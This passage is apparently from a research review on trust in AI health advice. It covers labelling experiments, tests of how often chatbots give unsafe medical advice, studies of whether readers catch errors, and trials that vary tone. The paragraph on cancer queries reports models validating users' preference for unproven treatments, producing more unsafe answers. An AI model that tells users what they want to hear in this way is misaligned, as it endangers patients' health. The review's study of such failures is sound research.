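Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed participants the same medical answers and changed only whether they were attributed to a doctor, an AI chatbot or a doctor working with AI. The four exchanges covered giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a physician had edited them and checked their accuracy.

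In the first experiment, with 1,050 people, answers labelled as a doctor's scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy and 0.28 higher for reliability than the same answers labelled as AI's. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so they were not rating AI lower on everything. Answers labelled as coming from a doctor working with AI scored no better than those labelled as coming from AI alone.

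In the second experiment, 1,230 adults who matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity were also less willing to follow the advice when the label mentioned AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the doctor's version would be more willing than a randomly chosen reader of the AI version about 59% of the time. At the end, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Of those who had seen the doctor's label, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% for the AI label, a difference easily explained by chance. Saving a link is a much smaller step than taking a medicine, but it is the only behaviour that Reis and colleagues measured.

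The penalty can also apply to doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor who used AI for administrative work at 3.80 for empathy and 3.66 for trust, compared with 4.00 and 3.88 for a doctor whose description did not mention AI.

One explanation is that people find it easier to believe that a machine understands them than that it cares about them. Rubin and colleagues tested this in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI, but the researchers told them that either a person or an AI had written it. Participants found replies that expressed shared feeling or concern more empathic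 if they thought a person had written them, but the label made almost no difference when the reply focused on understanding what they felt.

Many participants also chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from an AI. Some waited just to have a person read their message, even though that person would not reply. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggests that people value empathy partly for the time and effort it takes, and a chatbot's sympathy requires neither. If so, an AI label should lower the value of "I'm so sorry to hear that" more than the value of a clear explanation of a blood test. The medical evidence only partly fits this account, because Reis and colleagues' participants also thought the AI-labelled advice was less reliable.

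Some experiments find little or no penalty for labelling advice as AI-written. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. In their first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice for overall quality, for recognising the friend's feelings and for wanting to help. The label had no significant effect on any rating, although average ratings were slightly lower under the AI label. The researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, which may have made the AI label easier to ignore. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that AI replies to personal stories were still rated higher than human replies when readers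 knew who had written them.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Whether the advice sounds right may matter more than either tone or label, but these experiments leave it out. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested it in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations in which a fictional person got advice from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. One person asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, and another asked whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort.

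For each question, the researchers wrote one answer that matched common expectations and one that did not. For cholesterol, the expected answer was to cut saturated fat, and the surprising one was to cut carbohydrates but allow full-fat dairy. For chest discomfort, the expected answer was to seek emergency care at once, and the surprising one was to treat acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

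On a five-point scale, participants rated the nurse's advice at 3.53 for credibility, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The two AI sources did not differ significantly, so describing a chatbot as a medical specialist did not make its advice more credible. Expected advice scored 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12, a gap about as wide as the one between the nurse and the AI sources. When participants rated on a four-point scale whether the person should take the advice, expected advice scored 0.28 points higher than surprising advice, while the nurse's advice scored only about 0.15 higher than either AI's.

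The surprising answer scored 0.48 points below the expected one for credibility on chest discomfort, compared with 0.20 points below on cholesterol. This caution may be sensible, since someone who wrongly accepts advice to stay at home with chest pain may die, whereas wrongly rejecting it means an unnecessary trip to hospital. Scepticism about the full-fat dairy answer is also easy to defend, because mainstream guidelines still recommend cutting saturated fat to lower cholesterol. Landrum and colleagues, however, classed the surprising answers as accurate.

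Readers who judge advice by whether it sounds right are unlikely to notice a mistake that agrees with common sense. The researchers did not test clearly wrong advice, so they could not measure how often readers accept such mistakes. But they found that the preference for expected answers was about equally strong whichever of the three sources participants thought they were reading, including ChatGPT and a nurse.

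Participants also rated how well-meaning each source seemed. The nurse averaged 5.39 out of 7, ChatGPT 4.81 and the AI nurse 4.76. The questions covered honesty and bias more than friendliness, so the scores measure only part of perceived warmth. All three were above the middle of the scale, so people can evidently believe a chatbot is honest without thinking it is a person.

The penalty varied from person to person. People who agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do" tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less well-meaning. Both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.13), but an AI label may do least to restrain people who are already inclined to manage an illness without a doctor.

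### Whether the AI label protects readers

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, describes "two dueling effects" of text and label. People rate the AI's wording as more empathic, but they rate any text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. Two further experiments on health messages show that which effect is larger depends on what the AI's text is compared with.

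Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system, nearly all of them past or current patients. Participants read replies to invented messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. The AI's drafts were longer and more detailed than doctors' drafts, and they raised satisfaction by 0.30 points out of 5 and the feeling of being cared for by 0.43. Naming AI as the author instead of the clinician lowered satisfaction by only 0.13 points, and the drop was no larger for the possible cancer than for the prescription.

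Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer 75 health questions at about the same length as answers from health professionals. Their 142 participants trusted GPT-4's text 0.08 points more than the professionals' text, and trusted answers labelled as human 0.22 points more than answers labelled as AI. The table compares these results with the earlier ones, all on five-point scales. The last column compares AI text labelled as AI with human text labelled as human.

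| Study | Rating | Gain from AI text | Loss from AI label | Net result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Trust | 0.82 | 0.36 | +0.46 |
| Festor and colleagues | Quality of relationship advice | 0.44 | 0.17 | +0.27 |
| Cavalier and colleagues | Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.13 | +0.17 |
| Sun and colleagues | Trust | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.14 |

The AI label had more effect than the text only in Sun and colleagues' survey. One likely reason is that the answers were equally long, but the questions were also impersonal, such as "What to do for burns?", so GPT-4 had no worried patient to comfort. Each participant also saw both labels, which may have drawn attention to the difference. In the other three experiments, honest labelling reduced the AI's advantage but did not remove it.

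The penalty may be smaller still among the people who use chatbots most. The experimenters assigned labels at random, so many people who would never ask a chatbot about their health had to rate AI-labelled advice. In Reis and colleagues' experiments, people who saw more promise in AI rated such advice higher, and they are presumably more likely to use AI. Many readers also miss the label. Festor and colleagues reminded participants of the stated author three times, yet had to exclude 288 of 931 because they could not recall their instructions correctly. Missing the label hardly matters on ChatGPT's website, where users know they are talking to an AI, but it matters more when a clinic sends a message that an AI drafted. In Cavalier and colleagues' survey, replies with no stated author did about as well as replies under a clinician's name, so patients probably assume that a person wrote them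 unless the clinic says otherwise.

Even a large penalty from the AI label would protect readers only if it fell mainly on wrong answers, for example because the label prompted people to check. One of Sun and colleagues' participants said an AI label made them "view the information more critically", while another said it made no difference. None of these experiments compared responses to right and wrong advice, so they don't show which reaction is more common. In Reis and colleagues' experiments, a physician had checked every answer, so the AI label made participants more reluctant to follow sound advice.

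## Whether people notice when AI health advice is wrong

In recent tests, chatbots gave wrong or unsafe answers to between about 1% and 80% of health questions, depending on the model, the questions and how the testers defined failure. People therefore have to notice which answers are bad if they are to trust a chatbot the right amount.

### How often chatbots give wrong or unsafe advice

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report the results of NOHARM, a test that physicians and computer scientists from Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco, built from 100 clinical cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, giving advice that could have caused severe harm 8.9% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did worst, at 24.5%. These figures describe potential harm, including harm from incomplete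 advice, and nobody acted on the answers.

Test cases may not resemble what people ask. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the answers as high-risk in 20.6% of conversations in Nigeria, the lowest share of the four countries, and 26.3% in Pakistan, the highest. Questions about symptoms or existing conditions led to high-risk answers in 33% to 48% of cases, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information.

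The judge then reread some of the conversations with a summary of what each user had told ChatGPT earlier. It changed its rating to high-risk for about a quarter of those it had first rated low-risk. Advice to fast, for example, is dangerous for someone with an ulcer, but a reader could easily miss the error because fasting is harmless for most healthy adults.

The share of these ChatGPT conversations rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Part of the rise may be due to the scoring, since each conversation got the score of its worst message and longer conversations have more chances to include a bad one. High-risk answers are also not always false. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations, and in 44% of them the faults included playing down the problem or failing to refer the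 user to a professional.

Users' beliefs can also make the answers worse. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, tested 14 models released before autumn 2025. When the user favoured an unproven cancer treatment or doubted a proven one, 14.4% of conversations were unsafe, compared with 5.1% when the user's view agreed with the evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers in 0.8% of conversations, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 36.8%. However, nearly all the most serious failures involved users asking for promotional text for a blog, which few patients do.

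Chatbots also make mistakes in triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues gave OpenAI's health service 60 written cases in 16 variations. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The American Academy of Family Physicians reports in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that it also recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of non-urgent cases. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the service is designed for a conversation with follow-up questions.

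*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) supports a related objection, that the original test made the chatbot choose one of four letters. On an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 chose the right letter in only 4 of 25 trials, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. When messages were written the way patients write, five models chose the right level of care 70% of the time on average, ranging from 66.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health. Their results suggest that 52% is too high an estimate for everyday use, but the models still chose the wrong level of care in three out of ten cases on average.

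Models also do worse when they have less information. *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, by Cha, describes a study that tested 21 models on 29 cases from a medical handbook. The models were wrong 80% of the time when the details were sparse, but did well once they had the full case. Patients seldom know which details a doctor would want, so the same chatbot can be reliable for one person and unreliable for another with the same illness.

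### Errors that readers missed

The main evidence that people overlook errors comes from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025). The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians then judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed an answer as high-accuracy if nobody chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". They classed it as low-accuracy if most of the physicians chose "maybe" or "no", as happened with 44% of the answers.

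The researchers recruited 300 people, 100 for each of three experiments. Each person read ten questions, each with a doctor's answer, a high-accuracy GPT-3 answer or a low-accuracy GPT-3 answer. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 participants rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The ratings in the table are out of 5, except for validity, which was a yes-or-no question.

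| Rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Low-accuracy AI answers scored about as well as the doctors' answers. They scored slightly below high-accuracy AI answers for validity and trust, but these differences were not statistically significant. An experiment with 96 people could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart, so readers may have noticed some difference.

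One exchange shows why these errors are hard to notice. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to. A reader without medical training would see nothing in that reply to suggest it was wrong, and participants never had a second answer to compare it with.

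Some of the answers classed as low-accuracy may have been sound, however. "Maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the patient's situation, so a reader who accepted such an answer was not necessarily making a mistake. The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have lowered their ratings. In a further check, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while physicians who did not know it saw no significant difference.

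The doctors' answers are also a weak baseline. The researchers did not sort them by accuracy, and participants found them harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. A correct but unclear reply from a doctor could therefore get the same rating as a clear GPT-3 reply of doubtful accuracy.

The experiment does not show whether warmth misleads readers, because Shekar and colleagues did not vary tone. The three kinds of answer were similar in length, and sentiment-scoring software found no significant difference in how positive they were. GPT-3 is also several generations old. Newer models make fewer crude mistakes, but readers may find the remaining ones harder to notice.

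In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. High-accuracy AI answers scored 4.55 for trust under the doctor's label and 4.10 under the AI label. The label had no detectable effect on ratings of low-accuracy answers. Participants may have sensed a weakness in those answers that the doctor's label did not offset, though the groups were small.

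### Errors that readers caught

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that people were much better at noticing errors. In August 2025 they showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot. Three exchanges covered each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Five of the chatbot's 15 answers were inaccurate.

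Participants trusted inaccurate advice about 2 points less than accurate advice on a 7-point scale. Age, gender, confidence in understanding health information and past use of chatbots for medical advice made no significant difference. The share of participants who agreed that an answer was accurate ranged from 62% to 87% for the accurate answers, and from 11% (heartburn) to 36% (headache) for the inaccurate ones.

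The study's design probably made the errors easier to catch. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, and the numbering suggests that each inaccurate answer came directly after an accurate one about the same problem. Participants who had just read that chest pain could be a heart attack would find it easier to doubt an answer that played it down. The survey also asked about accuracy every time, which would make people more alert to errors. At home, people usually see only one answer, and nobody asks them whether it is accurate.

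The researchers judged which answers were accurate without having a clinician check them. The study included only five inaccurate answers, and the statistical model did not account for differences between individual exchanges. The 2-point drop in trust may therefore depend heavily on which five were used.

Denecke and Gabarron also compared answers written to sound confident with answers written to sound tentative. Participants rated the two kinds about equally confident, at 4.9 and 5.0 out of 7 on average. They rated accurate answers 5.4 for confidence and inaccurate ones 4.0, so they may have called an answer confident partly because they believed it. The next table averages the published ratings of willingness to follow the advice.

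| Willingness to follow, out of 7 | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.1 (5 answers) | 5.2 (5 answers) |
| Inaccurate advice | 2.6 (3 answers) | 3.7 (2 answers) |

Tone made almost no difference to participants' willingness to follow accurate advice. They were more willing to follow inaccurate advice when the wording was tentative, the opposite of what one would expect if confidence misled them. But the researchers used different advice for each tone. The confident errors concerned a rash, heartburn and a fever, while the tentative ones concerned chest pain and a headache, so the medical content could explain the whole difference. The survey also did not vary warmth, which is distinct from confidence.

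Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. Between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after an answer with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to 89% after an answer without one. Both the wording of the disclaimers and the seriousness of the problems varied. People need little prompting to see a doctor about chest pain, but a disclaimer may not persuade them to see one about a mild rash.

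### Why the two surveys disagree

The two surveys differ widely in d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. Shekar and colleagues' participants judged 95% of high-accuracy answers and 87% of low-accuracy ones valid, which gives a d′ of 0.52. Averaged across the exchanges, Denecke and Gabarron's participants judged 75% of accurate answers and 23% of inaccurate ones to be accurate, which gives a d′ of 1.43. Only Denecke and Gabarron offered a neutral option, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

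A more likely reason is that some errors were more obvious than others. Denecke and Gabarron's heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn "is never dangerous". Most people distrust the word "never" in medical advice, and 77% of participants rejected the answer. The headache answer said disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water. Most people have had a headache like that, and only 42% rejected the answer.

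Participants rejected the heartburn error most often, and rejected the chest pain error no more often than the headache one. These results do not support the researchers' suggestion that people spot errors about chest pain and a child's fever more easily than errors about heartburn and rashes because they know the first two can be serious. How plausible an error sounds seems to matter more than how dangerous the illness is. Landrum and colleagues' participants also preferred advice that matched common expectations, regardless of its stated source.

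GPT-3's weaker answers were mostly debatable or incomplete, and little in them clearly contradicted common sense. Current chatbots' mistakes are probably more like these than like "heartburn is never dangerous", and a convincing explanation can make them even harder to notice. If so, Denecke and Gabarron's survey overestimates how well people spot wrong advice in everyday use. Shekar and colleagues' experiment may underestimate it, since it counted debatable answers as errors.

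### When people have to decide what to do

Rating an answer is easier than using a chatbot to reach a decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a trial of 1,298 people in Britain with a preregistered analysis plan. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, then named the likely conditions and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some discussed the case with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

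Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Much of the loss occurred before trust could have any effect. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the chats, depending on the model, so about 26 percentage points had already been lost. In 30 chats that the researchers read, 16 users left out important details in their first message, and only seven of them supplied more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described almost the same signs of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie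 down in a dark room.

At least another 31 points were lost between the chat and the final answer, because a relevant condition had come up but the user did not name one. These users passed over a correct suggestion, which is the opposite of overtrust. Some may have doubted it, and others may have lost track of it among the alternatives.

Misplaced trust probably played a part as well. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. When asked to justify their choices, two users treated the model like a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Bean and colleagues did not record why each user accepted or ignored a suggestion, so their data cannot show how much of the failure was due to overtrust.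 Poor communication and missed correct advice account for more of it than blind acceptance does.

The trial dates from 2024, and current models may ask better questions, but its main lesson for testing is likely to last longer. Simulated patients played by a language model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how much it helps.

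In a randomised trial of 600 people in Germany, participants read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, and chose again. The researchers had entered the full description, so participants could not affect the advice by leaving anything out. Ada's advice raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT's left it almost unchanged (54.8% before and 54.2% after).

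After seeing ChatGPT's advice, 83% of people kept their first choice. Those who changed their minds usually chose more urgent care. As a result, correct choices of self-care fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Correct choices in emergencies rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but so few participants saw an emergency that the rise could be due to chance.

The trial also provides a rare direct count of overreliance. Of 36 people who had first chosen correctly and then received wrong advice from ChatGPT, 14 abandoned the right choice. This count is only a rough guide because the group was small and some of the trial's other figures on switching are inconsistent. In separate interviews with 24 people, some said they trusted ChatGPT because it answered their particular question directly, as a person would. Testing whether this trust leads people to accept wrong answers would require experiments that vary only the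 tone.

### Advice before a hospital visit

People who are ill may take a chatbot more seriously than people imagining a scenario. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues describe a month-long experiment at a large public hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. They offered randomly chosen patients free access to a chatbot before their appointments, and 17% of them used it.

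The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Access to the chatbot shifted patients' care in the same direction, lowering the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raising the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. If access affected only the patients who used the chatbot, prescriptions fell by about 27 points among them and testing rose by about 16.

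The shift occurred mainly with doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views, which suggests that patients brought up the advice in the consultation. Patients with access were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's recommendations. Doctors agreed that these patients were less compliant but thought they described their symptoms more clearly.

This is strong evidence that a chatbot can influence medical decisions, but not evidence of overreliance, because Chen and colleagues could not tell which of the missing prescriptions patients had needed. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so some patients were probably better off without them. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a marginally significant difference that gives no sign of harm.

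At the hospital, a doctor still examined every patient who came in and could correct the chatbot's mistakes. Some people never see a doctor after consulting AI. In a survey of about 5,600 US adults by West Health and Gallup, which Cha also reports, 14% of those who used AI for health information said its advice had led them to skip seeing a provider. Some of them will have avoided an unnecessary appointment, but others may have followed wrong advice.

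## Experiments that vary the tone of health advice

People miss some of the errors in AI health advice, but only an experiment that varies the tone can show whether warmth makes them miss more. Researchers have run such experiments with health chatbots since at least 2018, on subjects from vaccination to coffee. Tone had no detectable effect on people's decisions in the studies that measured them, though these studies were small. A warmer or chattier manner did sometimes raise trust.

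### What a decisive experiment needs

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The right answer is to avoid it unless a doctor agrees, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. A wrong answer would be that an ordinary dose is fine. In a decisive experiment, researchers would write each answer in both a neutral and a warm tone, perhaps adding "I can see why you'd worry about mixing medicines" to the warm versions. They would then randomly assign people to one of the four versions and record what each person does next.

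Experiments that compare tones need to keep the medical content the same, but reassurance can change that content. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, the neutral replies kept the medical information of the empathic ones, but one empathic phrase, "This is quite common, and your concern is understandable", also included a claim that the illness was common.

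Experiments that vary tone need both right and wrong advice, so that researchers can tell a general readiness to agree from a loss of judgement. Researchers should measure something people do, such as changing a decision, opening a source or choosing to call a pharmacist. They can't let patients take a dangerous combination of drugs, so participants usually decide for an imaginary patient, which removes most of the fear that a warm tone is meant to soothe. Participants must also notice the warmth, or a null result shows only that the rewriting failed to make the advice seem warmer.

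Finally, the experiment has to be large. Take the invented chatbot whose warm tone raised acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 70% and acceptance of right advice from 70% to 80%. If each person judges one answer, about 90 people per tone give an 80% chance of detecting the rise in accepted errors. Detecting the loss of discrimination, a fall in the gap from 20 points to 10, takes far more people in each of the four groups:

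n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² ≈ 650

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Each of the four products measures the spread of yes-or-no responses in one group. The study would need about 2,600 people in total, or fewer if each person were asked about several answers. This gives researchers with a modest budget a reason to test only wrong advice.

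### Sympathy, eeriness and vaccination

In an early experiment, Bingjie Liu and S. Shyam Sundar (2018) tested whether a health chatbot should express sympathy. *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023) summarises the experiment. Participants read a scripted conversation between a user and a chatbot. One version contained only advice, and the others added some form of empathy. Participants found the chatbot less eerie when it expressed sorrow for the user's problems, but more eerie when it claimed to understand the user's feelings.

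This result does not fit well with the more recent finding by Rubin and colleagues that people discount an AI's concern more than its understanding. Chatbots in 2018 could follow little of a conversation, so a claim to understand someone's feelings may have seemed stranger then than it does now. Finding a chatbot eerie is also different from distrusting it, and Liu and Sundar's participants were reading someone else's conversation.

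Later experiments by Seitz support the first two steps from tone to reliance. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention* reports that empathic wording made medical chatbots seem warmer, which raised trust and the intention to use them.

In late May and early June 2021, Trzebiński and colleagues had 196 Dutch-speaking adults in Belgium spend a few minutes putting their own questions to a chatbot. None had yet had a COVID-19 vaccine, so they had a real decision to make. For 101 of them, the chatbot's answers included phrases such as "I understand your concern" and "Good question!", and reminders that the choice was theirs. The other 95 used the same chatbot without these additions. Neither version gave deliberately false information.

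The added phrases brought no detectable benefit. Participants rated how far the chatbot supported their autonomy at 2.94 out of 5 with the phrases and 3.05 without them. Their willingness to use it again or recommend it averaged 3.15 with the phrases and 3.45 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The autonomy questionnaire included the statement "I felt understood during the conversation with the chatbot", so the empathic phrases do not seem to have affected participants much. An experiment of this size would usually detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but could easily miss a smaller one.

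The phrases did have a negative effect when the chatbot often replied that it did not understand. When such replies made up about 13% of its answers, the empathic wording lowered the autonomy rating by 0.41 points. The lower rating predicted less willingness to use the chatbot again and a very small drop in the intention to get vaccinated, about 0.06 points on a six-point scale. The drop in intention was only marginally significant. Trzebiński and colleagues argue that an empathic manner raises expectations, so failures become more annoying.

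That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not assign the failures at random. People who asked unusual questions would have received more failures and may have differed in other ways. The researchers also tested three other measures of conversation quality, and none changed the effect of empathy. The result for failures is still strong enough to remain statistically significant after a correction for four tests.

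One of those other measures was the share of replies that answered a question the user hadn't asked, which averaged 12.5%. These mistakes did not detectably turn people against the empathic wording. Current chatbots rarely say they don't understand, but they do give wrong answers that read well. If sympathy irritates people only when a chatbot openly fails, that irritation will seldom protect them from a bad answer today.

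The experiment also cannot separate the effect of empathy from the effect of telling people that the choice is theirs. A sentence such as "The final choice to get vaccinated is entirely up to you" is respectful, but it may also make the recommendation seem weaker.

### An empathic or a rational adviser

Gomez, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making*, measured participants' decisions directly. They wrote eight medical cases as everyday situations, such as a friend's child being ill, and gave each of 49 laypeople five of them. Participants rated how urgently the patient needed care on a scale from 0 to 100, consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4, and rated the case again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be empathic for 28 people and rational for 21. Both versions asked up to three questions about symptoms before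 giving advice, but the rational one explained why each question mattered.

Weight of advice, the fraction of the way a person moves from their initial answer to the advice, averaged 0.63 with the empathic chatbot and 0.62 with the rational one. Trust, satisfaction and the rated quality of the advice did not differ significantly either.

It would be easy to make too much of this. With groups of 21 and 28, the smallest difference that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was

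(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/21 + 1/28) ≈ 0.81 standard deviations

which psychologists usually call a large effect. In weight of advice, that is a difference of somewhere between 0.25 and 0.53, depending on how similar each person's five responses were. The empathic chatbot would have had to raise the average from 0.62 to at least 0.87 for the researchers to be fairly sure of noticing. In Reis and colleagues' experiments, naming an AI instead of a doctor changed ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations. To detect an effect of that size, Gomez and colleagues would have needed about 175 people for each version.

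The empathic version may also not have seemed empathic enough. Participants rated it 4.21 out of 5 for being responsive and warm and rated the rational version 3.99, a difference that was not significant. The wording clearly differed, as the two versions' scores from software that measures empathy in text were far apart. A chatbot that asks about symptoms one by one and explains why may have felt attentive whether or not it said "I'm sorry to hear about" the illness.

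Gomez and colleagues' measure did not distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. Someone who rated a case at 50, received advice equivalent to 62.5 and then lowered their rating to 37.5 would score 1, the same as someone who adopted the advice completely. Gomez and colleagues also converted each level of urgency into the midpoint of its range, so someone who already agreed with the advice could appear to follow it by adjusting their rating slightly.

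Participants' initial confidence had a clearer effect than tone. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the weight of advice fell by 0.18. Less confident people moved further toward the chatbot's advice, which is sensible if the adviser is more accurate than they are. The rational chatbot chose the right level of urgency in 55% of cases and the empathic one in 50%, compared with 35% for participants before the conversation. Afterwards, participants were right in 47% of cases, with hardly any difference between the two groups.

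Despite the average improvement, both versions of the chatbot failed to identify the cases in which patients could look after themselves. Some participants had recognised these cases unaided, so the cases could have been used to test whether an empathic chatbot talks people out of a right answer more often than a rational one. But Gomez and colleagues calculated the weight of advice across all cases together, so their comparison of tones does not isolate overreliance.

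### Friendly and scientific advice about coffee

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) came closer to the decisive design in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*. They had 57 people in the European Union or Britain read a conversation about coffee and heart health. A friendly chatbot used emojis, jokes and informal language, and a scientific one used statistics and technical terms. For example, the friendly chatbot said filtered coffee was "less likely to mess up your cholesterol levels", while the scientific one called it "less atherogenic".

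Both versions presented the same facts, and one of the three answers in each contained an error. The researchers varied which answer contained the error. Every answer linked to two pages with the correct information. Participants answered three true-or-false questions, one about each answer, and earned a small bonus for each correct response, equal to about 12 seconds of their pay.

Degachi and colleagues found no significant difference between the friendly and scientific chatbots in agreement, accuracy or trust. They had expected people to agree more with the scientific one and make more mistakes as a result. The friendly chatbot did not seem better-intentioned either, scoring 10.1 for benevolence on a scale from 3 to 15, compared with 10.6 for the scientific one. In comments, some participants called the friendly chatbot's manner nice and others found it off-putting.

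The study did not include a plain version of the chatbot, and the friendly version seemed less expert than the scientific one. In an earlier check, different people chose "health expert" to describe the scientific chatbot in 28 of 42 choices, and the friendly one in 11 of 44. If warmth raised reliance and seeming less expert lowered it, the two effects could have cancelled out. The friendly version was also not empathic, and the advice was about coffee, a topic that frightens few people.

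Each participant saw only one error. If people accepted about half of these errors, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the two tones only if it was at least about 37 percentage points. The answers were also an imperfect measure of reliance. One participant read that too much caffeine could cause headaches and fatigue, inferred that it could also cause dizziness, and got the question wrong. Another used the chatbot's false figure but happened to get the right answer.

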